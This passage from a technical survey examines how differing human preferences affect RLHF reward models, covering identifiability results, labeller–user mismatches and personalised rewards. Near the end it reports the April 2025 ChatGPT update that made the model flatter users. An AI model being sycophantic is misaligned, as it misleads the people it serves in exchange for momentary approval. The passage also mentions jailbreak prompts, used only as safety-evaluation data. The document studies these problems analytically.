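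If users chose less consistently, the data would distinguish these two populations. At a choice sharpness of 1, the joke wins 61% of comparisons in the first and 39% in the second, because people with more at stake choose more reliably. But other populations would then have the same win rate. In an earlier example, 70% of users gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 3, so it wins 52.6% of comparisons although its average effect is −0.2. It would win just as often if every user gained about 0.1. Procaccia and colleagues extended the theorem to Bradley–Terry choices, and Shirali and colleagues to any model in which choice probabilities change continuously with utility.

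A method can still succeed on many populations, or on every population that meets an extra assumption, such as the symmetry that Aouad and colleagues use. But we may not be able to tell from anonymous comparisons whether the assumption holds. For example, the population whose users all gain 0.1 satisfies symmetry and the 70–30 population does not, yet both produce the same data.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much lasting disagreement is consistent with a single split in people's choices. They score a choice of the first output as +1, a choice of the second as −1 and no preference as 0, and assume that people without a preference flip a coin when forced to choose. Each person has an average score over many hypothetical repetitions of the choice. The variance of those averages across people, τ, measures lasting disagreement. It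 is 0 if everyone has the same average and 1 if half the people always prefer the first output and the other half always prefer the second.

A 70–30 split is compatible with any τ from 0 to 0.84. As before, everyone might waver, or there might be two groups with firm, opposing preferences. Alternatively, 40% of people might firmly prefer the first output while the other 60% don't care. These cases call for different responses, and no test based only on anonymous forced choices can reliably show which response is right.

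### What extra information reveals

Small changes to the questions would separate the three groups of email users, assuming that people with a ranking always follow it:

| What the developer records | Polarised | Mixed | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of A over B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Choices of B when all three drafts are on offer | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| People who repeat their own choice on the same pair | 100% | 100% | 50% |
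| People who use a "no preference" button | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues proved that repeated labels identify τ. The rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier choice, equals τ/2. If 70% of people firmly prefer one answer and 30% firmly prefer the other, two different people disagree 42% of the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so τ is 0.84. A "no preference" button measures how often people have no preference, so a developer who collects both repeated labels and "no preference" responses can tell all three causes apart.

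Doing this for one pair of outputs takes a lot of data. With the settings of Saravanan and colleagues' simulations and a 5% chance of error, their guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated comparisons and 36,000 ordinary ones. Guarantees like this are conservative, and the simulations used at most 64 repeats and 512 ordinary labels per pair. But MultiPref has only four labels per pair, so a developer would have to combine evidence from many similar pairs. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data.

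**Two linked labels per person.** A developer can also learn something from knowing that two labels came from the same person, without knowing who it was. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict how likely one person is to make two particular choices. Evaluating it for the same choice made twice gives an estimate of how much the chance of that choice varies between people. Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives the approximate variance in utility gaps, *V*. They then correct DPO's predicted win rate for a pair:

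$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

Here Δ̄ is the average utility gap, and σ″, the second derivative of the logistic function, describes how the curve bends. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term, as if everyone had the average gap. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured compromise outputs, while the corrected version favoured the outputs with the highest average utility.

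The correction can also make scores less accurate. For the option that 70% of users like and 30% strongly dislike, ordinary fitting gives a score of about 0.10. At the strength the theory recommends, the correction raises this to 0.17, further from the true average of −0.2. The variance measures how much users differ, but not which group has stronger preferences.

**A label from every type of user.** If the developer knows the types and gets a label from each of them on every pair, average utility becomes recoverable. Shirali and colleagues do this by training only on unanimous labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all the types agree on one output rather than the other are

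$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

where Δ_u is type *u*'s utility gap. The exponent is the sum of the gaps, so strong preferences get their full weight. Suppose two of three equally common types gain 1 from an option and the other loses 3. The option wins 50.3% of all the labels. When the three types agree, however, they reject it 73% of the time, which correctly reflects the negative average.

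The drawback is that they agree on only 9% of occasions. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types of user, a loss that trains the language model directly on such data can guarantee finding the best policy only if it discards every disagreement. In their test on relabelled chatbot conversations, using the unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%. But they kept drawing simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

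With enough varied comparisons from a known user, a developer can estimate that user's utilities separately. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows this for utilities that are weighted sums of features, such as an email's length and warmth. If the developer knows how often the user picks each output in a pair, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the utility gap between the two outputs. Each gap gives one equation, so finding ten unknown weights takes ten sufficiently different pairs. A reward model built on a language model can have thousands of features, and few users will make thousands of comparisons.

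**Choices among three outputs.** Chidambaram and colleagues also show that having each user choose once among three outputs can be enough to reveal that users want different things, whereas having each choose once between two is not. If half the users have exactly the opposite weights to the other half, every pair splits 50–50, however strong the weights are. But if the short, medium and long drafts are worth 2, 0 and −2 to half the users and −2, 0 and 2 to the rest, then at a choice sharpness of 1 the medium draft wins only 12% of three-way choices and the others win 44% each. Indifferent users would choose each draft a third of the time.

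The general result comes from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues. With unlimited users and one such choice from each, it is possible to work out how every combination of weights is distributed across the population. The theorem assumes that

- utility is a weighted sum of known features, and choices follow the logistic formula
- the features vary enough, in every direction, to separate one taste from another
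- the outputs that people see are unrelated to their tastes
- extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages, average squares and higher moments to determine it.

The outputs must vary because choices among A, B and C alone would not distinguish the mixed group from the indifferent one. If the assistant also offered a draft exactly halfway between two others, people with tastes would choose it less than a third of the time, while indifferent people would choose it exactly a third of the time. The condition that outputs are unrelated to tastes is harder to meet in a released product, because people who write to customers and people who write to friends get different drafts and may also have different tastes.

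Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who chose the phrase that best suited their personality. Two of the three personalities were exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and an algorithm grouped the users into types and trained a model for each type:

| Accuracy of the best model for each personality | First opposite | Second opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
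| Choices between two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate training with the true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposed personalities, but accuracy stayed far below what was possible when the types were known. A theorem about unlimited data does not establish how quickly a method learns from limited data.

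A single pair of opposed types shows that two-way choices can fail to reveal different preferences, but such choices might still be enough under stronger assumptions. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies populations of a few Bradley–Terry types. It notes that identifiability is harder to establish from pairs alone than from pairs and triples together, and that other researchers have relied on groups of comparisons from the same user.

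**Strength-of-preference ratings** would solve the problem of average utility if people could report their utilities on a shared scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting scores to such reports by least squares gives the average utility of each output. In the joke example, the average reports would be 1 and −1, which would distinguish the two populations.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill, 2025) collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for one response over another. It argues that training involves trade-offs between prompts, such as correcting a fact in one answer or improving the style of another, and that comparisons within each prompt cannot show which matters more. Adding these judgements to training improved results on benchmarks including Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts for chatbots.

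Money is an imperfect scale for comparing how much different users care, though. A low-income student might offer $5 for information about the Pell Grant and a wealthy one $20 to avoid a paragraph of clutter, even though the information matters far more to the first student than avoiding the clutter does to the second. Ratings out of ten have a similar problem, because one person's 8 may be another's 6.

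Users' stated reasons can let a developer infer a whole ranking from one comparison. Someone who picks A over B "because shorter is always better" would presumably also pick B over a longer response, C. Another person might pick A because B contained a mistake, which wouldn't reveal a preference about length. Stated reasons are only as accurate as people's knowledge of why they chose, and they don't measure how much anyone would gain. They are most useful for finding which features users disagree about, so that a developer knows what to ask next.

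### Predicting a spread of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, a way to look for hidden differences without collecting new data. The model predicts a distribution of possible utilities for each output instead of one score. This distribution is meant to show how the output's value varies with the hidden context.

The simpler version predicts a mean *m*(*a*) and a standard deviation *s*(*a*) for each output *a*, and assumes a normal distribution. If someone chose *a* over *b*, the loss is

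$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{m(a)-m(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*t*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *t*. The fraction inside is the gap between the means, divided by the combined spread. With a gap of 1 and standard deviations of 0.5, the model predicts that *a* wins 92% of the time. With standard deviations of 2, it predicts 64%. A second, "categorical" version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced utility levels. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the chance that a random draw for *a* exceeds one for *b*, with ties counting half.

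The model can learn how much an output's value varies between people only from comparisons with different alternatives. For example, the short draft beat both a good letter and a clumsy copy 60% of the time. Its win rate hardly depended on the quality of the alternative, which suggests that its value varies a lot between people.

To summarise a whole dataset, they use a measure of explained variance:

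$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of } m(a) \text{ across outputs}}{\text{variance of } m(a) \text{ across outputs} + \text{average of } s(a)^2}$$

If *r*² is 1, the outputs explain all the variation in utility. Lower values mean that the model attributes more of the variation to hidden context.

Their main test, in 2023, used an Anthropic dataset of chatbot conversations. Labellers had judged some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the researchers hid which standard applied. At first the models could guess it, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When it used the same standard as the original labeller, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time. They then trained models based on Llama-2-7B:

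| *r*² by training data | Mean and standard deviation | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave a clearly lower *r*² for the mixed data. But *r*² means little by itself, because a value of 0.53 came from mixed labels in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other. A developer with a single pooled dataset would have nothing to compare its *r*² with.

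The researchers also tested whether using the spread could make a reward model safer. They paired a safe answer with an unsafe one for each of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the unsafe answer higher on 25.1% of the prompts. The categorical version did so on 13.4% when the researchers ranked answers by the 1st percentile of the predicted spread, near its low end. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

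Predicting a spread of scores helped only when the ranking used the low end of that spread. With ranking by mean score, the categorical model put the unsafe answer first on 32.1% of prompts and the normal-distribution model did so on 30.5%, both worse than the ordinary model. The low end helps because an unsafe answer can be very good by one standard and very bad by the other. For example, an unsafe answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 has a 1st percentile of about −2.7. A refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 1st percentile of about −0.2, so the refusal ranks higher.

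The same caution would be harmful in the college example. The answer with the Pell Grant information has a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, while the answer without it has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If the normal-distribution model learned these values exactly, the 1st percentiles would be about −7.3 and −0.1, so the assistant would leave the information out. The grant answer would score worse because its extremely high value to a few people raises the standard deviation, even though it hurts nobody badly.

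### How far to trust the predicted spread

In all three groups of email users, the drafts win equally often, so the fitted means are equal. The formula then predicts a 50% win rate whatever the standard deviations are, and training therefore does not favour a large spread for the polarised users or a small one for the indifferent users.

Shirali and colleagues proved more generally that no method that minimises a loss summed over anonymous comparisons can reliably estimate how much utility gaps vary between users, even with unlimited data. Most practical training methods work this way, including distributional preference learning. The model gets a definite answer in other cases because it assumes a shape for the distribution and treats the utilities of different outputs as independent. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not establish when the predicted spreads are accurate. A wide spread is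 a good reason to look at an output more closely, but it doesn't measure how many users object to it or how strongly.

The 2023 test also used an artificial mixture of two labelling standards, which is a much sharper division than most differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues later tried similar models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where real people had disagreed. Predicting a spread helped only moderately in identifying contested pairs. A version resembling the 2023 method, with independent normal spreads, did worse than versions trained to match the distribution of labels. Those versions need several labels per pair, which many datasets lack.

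Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to fill that gap with simulated labels in *Beyond the Binary*. They asked Llama 3 70B for ten judgements on each training pair and trained a reward model to score the two responses further apart when those judgements agreed. For 150 test pairs, three people estimated how ten others would vote. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several acceptable answers, and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer. The improvement is small, and the method relies on a language model to predict where people disagree.

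### Reproducing the splits with several reward models

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, accept that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the true mix of preferences. They look for any set of reward models that would produce the same splits. Each model *j* has a weight *w*_j, and the weights add up to 1. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every prompt and pair of answers,

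$$\sum_j w_j \times \mathbf{1}[\,r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)\,] = \text{share of people who prefer } y_1 \text{ to } y_2$$

The term in bold is 1 if model *j* scores *y*₁ higher and 0 otherwise. If 70% of people prefer the short draft, models with 70% of the total weight should score it higher. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two sides.

A small set of models can closely match the preference splits in a population of any size. Using the preferences of *k* randomly drawn people as the models gives an expected squared error of at most 1/(4*k*) on any pair. With 25 models, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points. Finding a set that matches perfectly is much harder. Halpern and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP (which most computer scientists doubt), no efficient algorithm can do it in general, even for a single prompt with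 every split known.

They therefore build the set one model at a time. They train the first model on the observed vote shares, and each later model on the difference between those shares and the current set's predictions, then readjust all the weights. They tested this with models based on Llama-3-8B on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On new prompts, two to four models usually matched the vote shares better than any single model, and the benefit levelled off at around six.

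A single model is easy to beat in that comparison, because it counts as predicting 100% for whichever answer it scores higher. On a 70–30 split, its squared error is at least 0.3², or 0.09. A Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 0.85 predicts 70% for the same pair, but this definition of calibration depends only on which answer scores higher.

A calibrated set can also misrepresent everyone. Two models that rank the email drafts A, B, C and C, B, A reproduce every 50–50 split, but so do two that rank them B, A, C and C, A, B. The medium draft, B, comes first for half the models in the second set and for none in the first. Halpern and colleagues point out that pairwise data cannot show how many people would rank an answer top among several, which would take rankings of, or choices among, more than two answers.

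They suggest using such a set to show users a range of answers, let them pick the model they like, or choose a model at random for each request. The results depend on which set the training happened to find. If the users were really the mixed group and the developer trained the models that rank the drafts A, B, C and C, B, A, a third of users would want the medium draft, which neither model would favour.

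## Do labels from one group of people serve another?

Even reward models that reproduced every labeller's preferences exactly would describe only the labellers, and the people who later use the system may want different things. The builders of an early chat agent encountered several versions of this problem in 2000, when they let an online community train it.

### Cobot, an agent trained by a community

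LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world where users move between rooms, talk, and type actions such as "hug". Researchers at AT&T Labs connected a software agent called Cobot to it. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held between five and twenty people. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe how they used reinforcement learning to teach the agent when to speak up.

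Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, bring up sport or politics, comment on the mood in the room, introduce two users, or start a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces a feeling and everyone who shares it joins in. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and hugs and spanks counted as weaker rewards and punishments. From May to October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users gave 3,171 rewards and punishments, counting repeated responses to one action once.

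A few people supplied many of the training labels. One of them, "User M", gave 594 of the 3,171 labels, or 19%. Only 15 users gave 50 or more, and 218 gave 20 or fewer.

Cobot's makers learned a separate policy for each user instead of pooling these labels, and Cobot chose its actions from a mixture of the policies of whoever was present. One reason was that users clearly had different personalities and preferences, so the system had to take account of who was in the room. Labels were also scarce, at fewer than 700 a month, and a single policy would have needed many more to learn how much the presence of each of 250 people mattered. Finally, the makers expected a few users to give far more feedback than the rest, and they didn't want those users to dominate.

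The policy that Cobot learned for User M, who loved roll calls, chose one 99% of the time, compared with 22% for an agent picking actions at random. Suppose M was in a room with four people whose policies were close to random, and Cobot mixed the five policies with equal weight. It would start a roll call about 38% of the time, and about 22% of the time after M left. If the makers had pooled everyone's labels instead, M would have supplied nearly a fifth of the training data for all users, including those who never met M.

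Separate policies limited M's influence, but they could not reveal what quieter users wanted. For most users, the learned policy stayed close to random. Some may have had no strong preferences, and others may have given too little feedback for Cobot to learn theirs.

Researchers usually check that reinforcement learning is working by looking for a rise in average reward. Cobot's average reward fell, even though its behaviour moved strongly towards M's preferences whenever M was present. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users got bored with actions they had enjoyed when they were new, and that satisfied users stopped bothering to give feedback.

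The second explanation has better evidence. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) plots the total amount of feedback as well as the average reward, and both fell. They fell even for M and another dedicated trainer, "User S", whose preferences Cobot had learned well. The evidence for boredom comes mostly from the researchers' own experience of LambdaMOO. A developer who sees only the rewards cannot tell a bored user from a contented one, because both give less feedback.

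### Three gaps between labellers and users

The most obvious gap comes from who the developer asks. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. The prompts they worked on came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom had come off a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these customers did not represent everyone who might use a language model.

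Labels also depend on the instructions labellers receive. InstructGPT's labellers had to guess what the customer wanted, while Zhang and colleagues told the 3,603 annotators of Community Alignment to rely only on their own opinions and preferences. The same person could reasonably choose different answers in the two projects.

Recruiting a wider range of people does not necessarily close this gap. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains a wide range of people, from a representative one, which contains them in roughly the same proportions as the population. A pool with 50 people from each of ten countries is diverse, but it represents a product's users only if those users are spread evenly across the ten countries. A representative pool, however, may include too few people from a small group to learn what that group wants. If the group makes up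 1% of users, a representative pool of 500 will include about five of its members.

A second gap arises when users decide whether and how often to label. Meta's chatbot users put a heart on only about one reply in a thousand. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows users two answers and prompts them to pick the better one. Users know what they meant by their questions, but nobody checks that they read both answers before clicking.

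Cai and Li's solution is to generate the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other, and see how often each user picks the stronger one. If a share μ of the population prefers the stronger model's answers, they assume that

$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. When μ is 0.74, as for one pair of models they used, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time and a careless one 50%. The developer then drops the users with the lowest estimated attentiveness.

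This filter can also remove careful users with unusual tastes. Suppose a user reads every answer but dislikes the stronger model's long ones, so she picks that model only 30% of the time. Since η cannot be negative, her best-fit η is zero, and the developer discards her labels as careless. Dawid and Skene's method produced a similar error with Dev and Elif.

In Cai and Li's experiments, keeping only the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 58% to 64% in another. But all 400 users were simulated, and their attentive choices were all based on the same reward model, so no attentive user had unusual tastes. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their average preferences differ. They also point out that choices alone can be ambiguous. Someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be attentive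 and slightly prefer it, or might be mostly careless but always prefer it when paying attention.

The third gap is time. Cobot's users tired of its jokes, and users of a modern assistant may come to dislike a style that they once rated highly. Unreliable answers can look like a change in taste, though. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same side 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better", although their tastes had probably changed little. A developer who asks people the same questions a year apart should therefore compare how often their answers changed with how often they change within a week.

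### When the majority reverses

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) states that pooled training assumes the labellers represent the target users. Otherwise the model won't suit those users, because it predicts the labellers' average opinion.

Suppose 60% of the people who labelled drafts for the email assistant prefer short ones, but only 40% of its later users do. As in the earlier 60–40 example, a weak penalty can lead the trained assistant to write the short draft 98% of the time. About 40% of the later users would then get the draft they prefer, compared with 60% if the assistant always wrote the long one.

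Any of the three gaps could produce these numbers:

| Gap | How 40% of users becomes 60% of labels | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asked different people | 80% of people who write for work want short drafts, and 20% of everyone else. People who write for work are two-thirds of labellers but one-third of users. | Multiply the weight of each work writer's labels by ½, and of everyone else's by 2 |
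| Some users labelled more than others | Of 100 users, the 40 who want short drafts give nine labels each, and the 60 who want long drafts give four each. | Give each person the same total weight |
| Preferences changed | Of every 100 people, 20 switch from short drafts to long ones after labelling. | Collect new labels |

The first correction works only if the labellers in each group want the same things as the users in that group. If the work writers who agree to label are less busy than the rest, and so more willing to read a long draft, reweighting by occupation will not fix this. Reweighting also makes the results less precise. With these weights, 900 labels are about as informative as 600 from a representative sample, because a third of the labellers carry two-thirds of the weight.

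The second correction requires a record of who gave each label, so it can't be used when labels are pooled anonymously. Even with that record, the developer learns nothing about users who never label anything.

### Why a random test split hides the problem

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of training. If they choose these comparisons at random, the test data has the same bias as the training data. In the email example, 60% of the test comparisons favour the short draft. A model that always predicts the short draft therefore scores 60%, which is the best any model can do without information about who is choosing. The developer has no reason to suspect that the model will be wrong about most later users.

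*Beyond Demographics* (2025), on predicting how individuals judge texts, distinguishes two ways of splitting the data. The first tests the model on new texts, but the same people can appear in training and testing. The second tests it only on people who are absent from the training data. This is harder, but the new people still come from the same pool as those used in training. To find the problem in the email example, a developer needs labels from the population that will use the product.

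| What the developer holds back | What is new in the test | Score in the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Random comparisons | The comparisons | 60% |
| Everything from some of the labellers | The people, but not the pool they come from | About 60% |
| Comparisons from later users | The population | 40% |

Splitting by person is still worthwhile when labellers write their own prompts. If one labeller is a lawyer who asks only about contracts and likes long answers, a pooled model can learn to score long answers about contracts higher. This would raise the model's test score under a random split, because the test set would include other comparisons by the lawyer. A split by person would show whether anyone else who asks about contracts also prefers long answers.

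### Tests on people who gave no labels

In OpenAI's 2022 tests, InstructGPT and its reward models did almost as well with new labellers as with those who had supplied the training data. This is good evidence that the model had not just learned the quirks of 40 people. But InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 in ways that almost everyone values. It followed explicit instructions more reliably and made up facts less often, and labellers preferred the largest version to GPT-3 85% of the time. We can learn little from such a test about pairs of answers on which people's tastes differ. Ouyang and colleagues called the result preliminary and said more work was needed on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

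PRISM allows a test with a more varied pool, since its participants came from 75 countries. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on comparisons from 1,113 of them correctly predicted 64% of the choices of 278 others. That is clearly better than chance, so people in this pool have a good deal in common. Differences between people may not explain all of the remaining 36%, because some of those choices were probably unpredictable even for someone who knew the participant well.

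In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels stay useful over time. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on the pooled PRISM comparisons. Two years after the original study, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, returned to talk to this model and three others without knowing which was which. The participants preferred the model trained on pooled comparisons to the same Llama model without the extra training. Adapting a model to each person's own past labels gave only a marginal further gain.

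So pooled labels from a varied group can still be useful two years later. But the participants had supplied some of the training labels themselves, so the study did not test whether the labels work for people outside the group. About a third of the original 1,500 volunteered to return, and they may like chatbots more than those who didn't.

### Does it matter whose labels a developer uses?

People of different ages seem to prefer different models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain each talk to two anonymous models at once, out of 28 in the study, and pick the better one. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but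 fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

A developer who asked only young adults would therefore have chosen a model that older users liked less. But ranks can exaggerate such differences, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, and a small change in votes can move a model several places. Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to match census data, and they criticise Chatbot Arena for relying on anonymous visitors who choose to take part. They work for Prolific, which recruits study participants, so they have a commercial interest in that argument. Weighting can still matter a great deal. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses votes from their project, including 14,266 from the largest ethnic group and 1,392 from the smallest. Without weights,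 the largest group would have about ten times the influence of the smallest.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model behaves differently depending on who labelled its training data. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

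The team then trained versions of seven language models on different groups' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and on Black participants' ratings was 0.046. These differences are statistically significant but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and on men's.

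The choice of labellers changed the models' behaviour, but the experiment does not show which model would serve which group better. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by one standard of emotional awareness. Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the original answers, so they may have had a different standard, and a model trained on their ratings could suit them better even if GPT-4o-mini scored it lower. To find out, researchers would have to ask each group which model it prefers. Demographic groups are also a rough guide to what individuals want. Ali and colleagues found only modest agreement about toxicity within each group.

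In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried to correct an unrepresentative pool of labellers using sortition, the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies. They drew a panel of 145 PRISM participants who together roughly matched American adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They trained one version of a model on the panel's labels alone and another on everyone's labels, with each person weighted by their chance of being drawn for the panel. Both methods set a person's influence regardless of how many comparisons they had made.

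They then compared the models' behaviour with 75 principles that a representative American panel had produced in an earlier project. Both versions did better than a model trained on the unweighted pool, and the version trained on the panel alone did best.

The success of the panel-only version is hard to attribute to better representation. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting everyone by their chance of selection gives the same training objective as averaging over all the panels the lottery could draw. Both versions therefore target the same population, and the panel-only version's lead must have some other cause, such as the smaller amount of training data or which people happened to be drawn, since the main experiments used only one panel. The improvement from weighting everyone is more relevant to whether reweighting helps, but the researchers measured it against written principles,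 not the choices of new users. The panel also included people recruited outside the United States, who may differ from Americans of the same age, religion and education.

Studies with simulated raters are weaker evidence. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each of the 530 participants. It reproduced the overall ranking of the models, but its predictions of individual judgements fell far short of the limit set by people's own consistency, and the simulated users were far more alike than the real ones. A developer who used simulated users to test for differences between groups could easily miss those differences.

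Other simulations give raters different preferences by design. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) programmed 20 raters to prefer concise answers, 20 to prefer detailed ones and 20 to prefer technical ones. They trained a pooled reward model on three-quarters of the raters and tested it on the rest. It predicted 46.9% of their choices correctly, with accuracy ranging from 40.3% for the worst-served group to 56.2% for the best-served.

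The three groups were the same size, although Gopinadh and colleagues interpret this as a majority dominating two minorities. The test used only about 240 of the dataset's 971 comparisons, so guessing would often give a score as low as 46.9%. The result suggests that a simple model failed to learn anything useful from conflicting labels, but it provides little evidence about how much real minorities lose.

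### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

The best-known failure involving labels from users is the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI says thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It says they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

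Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on its small trial with users. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. It had a similar weakness to a random test split, because it checked the model against the same kind of approval that had helped to train it.

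This case shows more about short-term approval than about differing preferences. Suppose all of ChatGPT's users were identical, and each enjoyed praise at the time but wished a week later that they had received honest criticism. Pooling their ratings would hide no differences between them, but the ratings would still push the model towards flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Under simplifying assumptions, the reward model favours agreement when the population's comparisons between agreeing and disagreeing answers favour agreement overall, whether everyone has that preference or only some people do.

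The problem also occurs when people are paid to give labels rather than choosing to press a button. Kirk and colleagues found that training on labels from PRISM's paid participants made models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits after conversations that could be as short as two minutes.

In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that no single default could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, and it promised a choice of personalities. But it blamed the update's behaviour on too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Neither account shows whether the people who gave a thumbs-up differed from those who objected to the flattery.

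OpenAI could have distinguished between the two explanations by asking the people who had approved of flattering answers, a few weeks later, whether those answers had helped them. If most had changed their minds, the ratings had measured only their approval at the time. If they were still happy while other users objected, the two groups wanted different things, and one default personality could not have satisfied both.

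## Does learning a separate objective for each user solve the problem?

If some ChatGPT users want praise and others want criticism, a developer could train towards a different score for each user. A personalised reward model takes the user *u* as an input along with the prompt *x* and the answer *y*, so that *r*(*x*, *y*) becomes *r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*). The woman with the email assistant would then get short, plain drafts again, whatever the other ten thousand users click. Cobot's separate policies worked in a similar way.

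The main difficulty, as with Cobot, is that most people give too few labels to learn from. A developer needs about 100 comparisons from one user to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, how often she prefers short drafts, and length is only one of the things she cares about. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. Practical methods therefore also use other people's labels, which requires an assumption about how people resemble one another. Five clicks can reveal a lot about a user if that assumption is good, but a bad assumption leads the method to attribute other people's preferences to her.

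### Four ways to borrow from other users

The simplest assumption is that users fall into a few types. Training alternates between guessing each user's type and fitting one reward model to each type's labels. A new user only has to make enough choices to show which type she belongs to.

Suppose two-thirds of the email assistant's users pick the short draft 80% of the time, and the other third pick it 20% of the time. Across all users, the short draft wins 60% of comparisons. A new user, Farah, picks the long draft in four of her first five comparisons. The odds that she belongs to the first group start at 2 to 1. Her one short choice multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each long choice divides them by 4, which leaves 2 × 4/256, or 1 to 32. After five comparisons, the developer can be 97% sure that she belongs to the group that usually prefers long drafts.

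That confidence comes from assuming that nobody falls between the two types. If Farah writes long emails to clients and short ones to friends, and her first five emails went to clients, her friends will now get long emails too.

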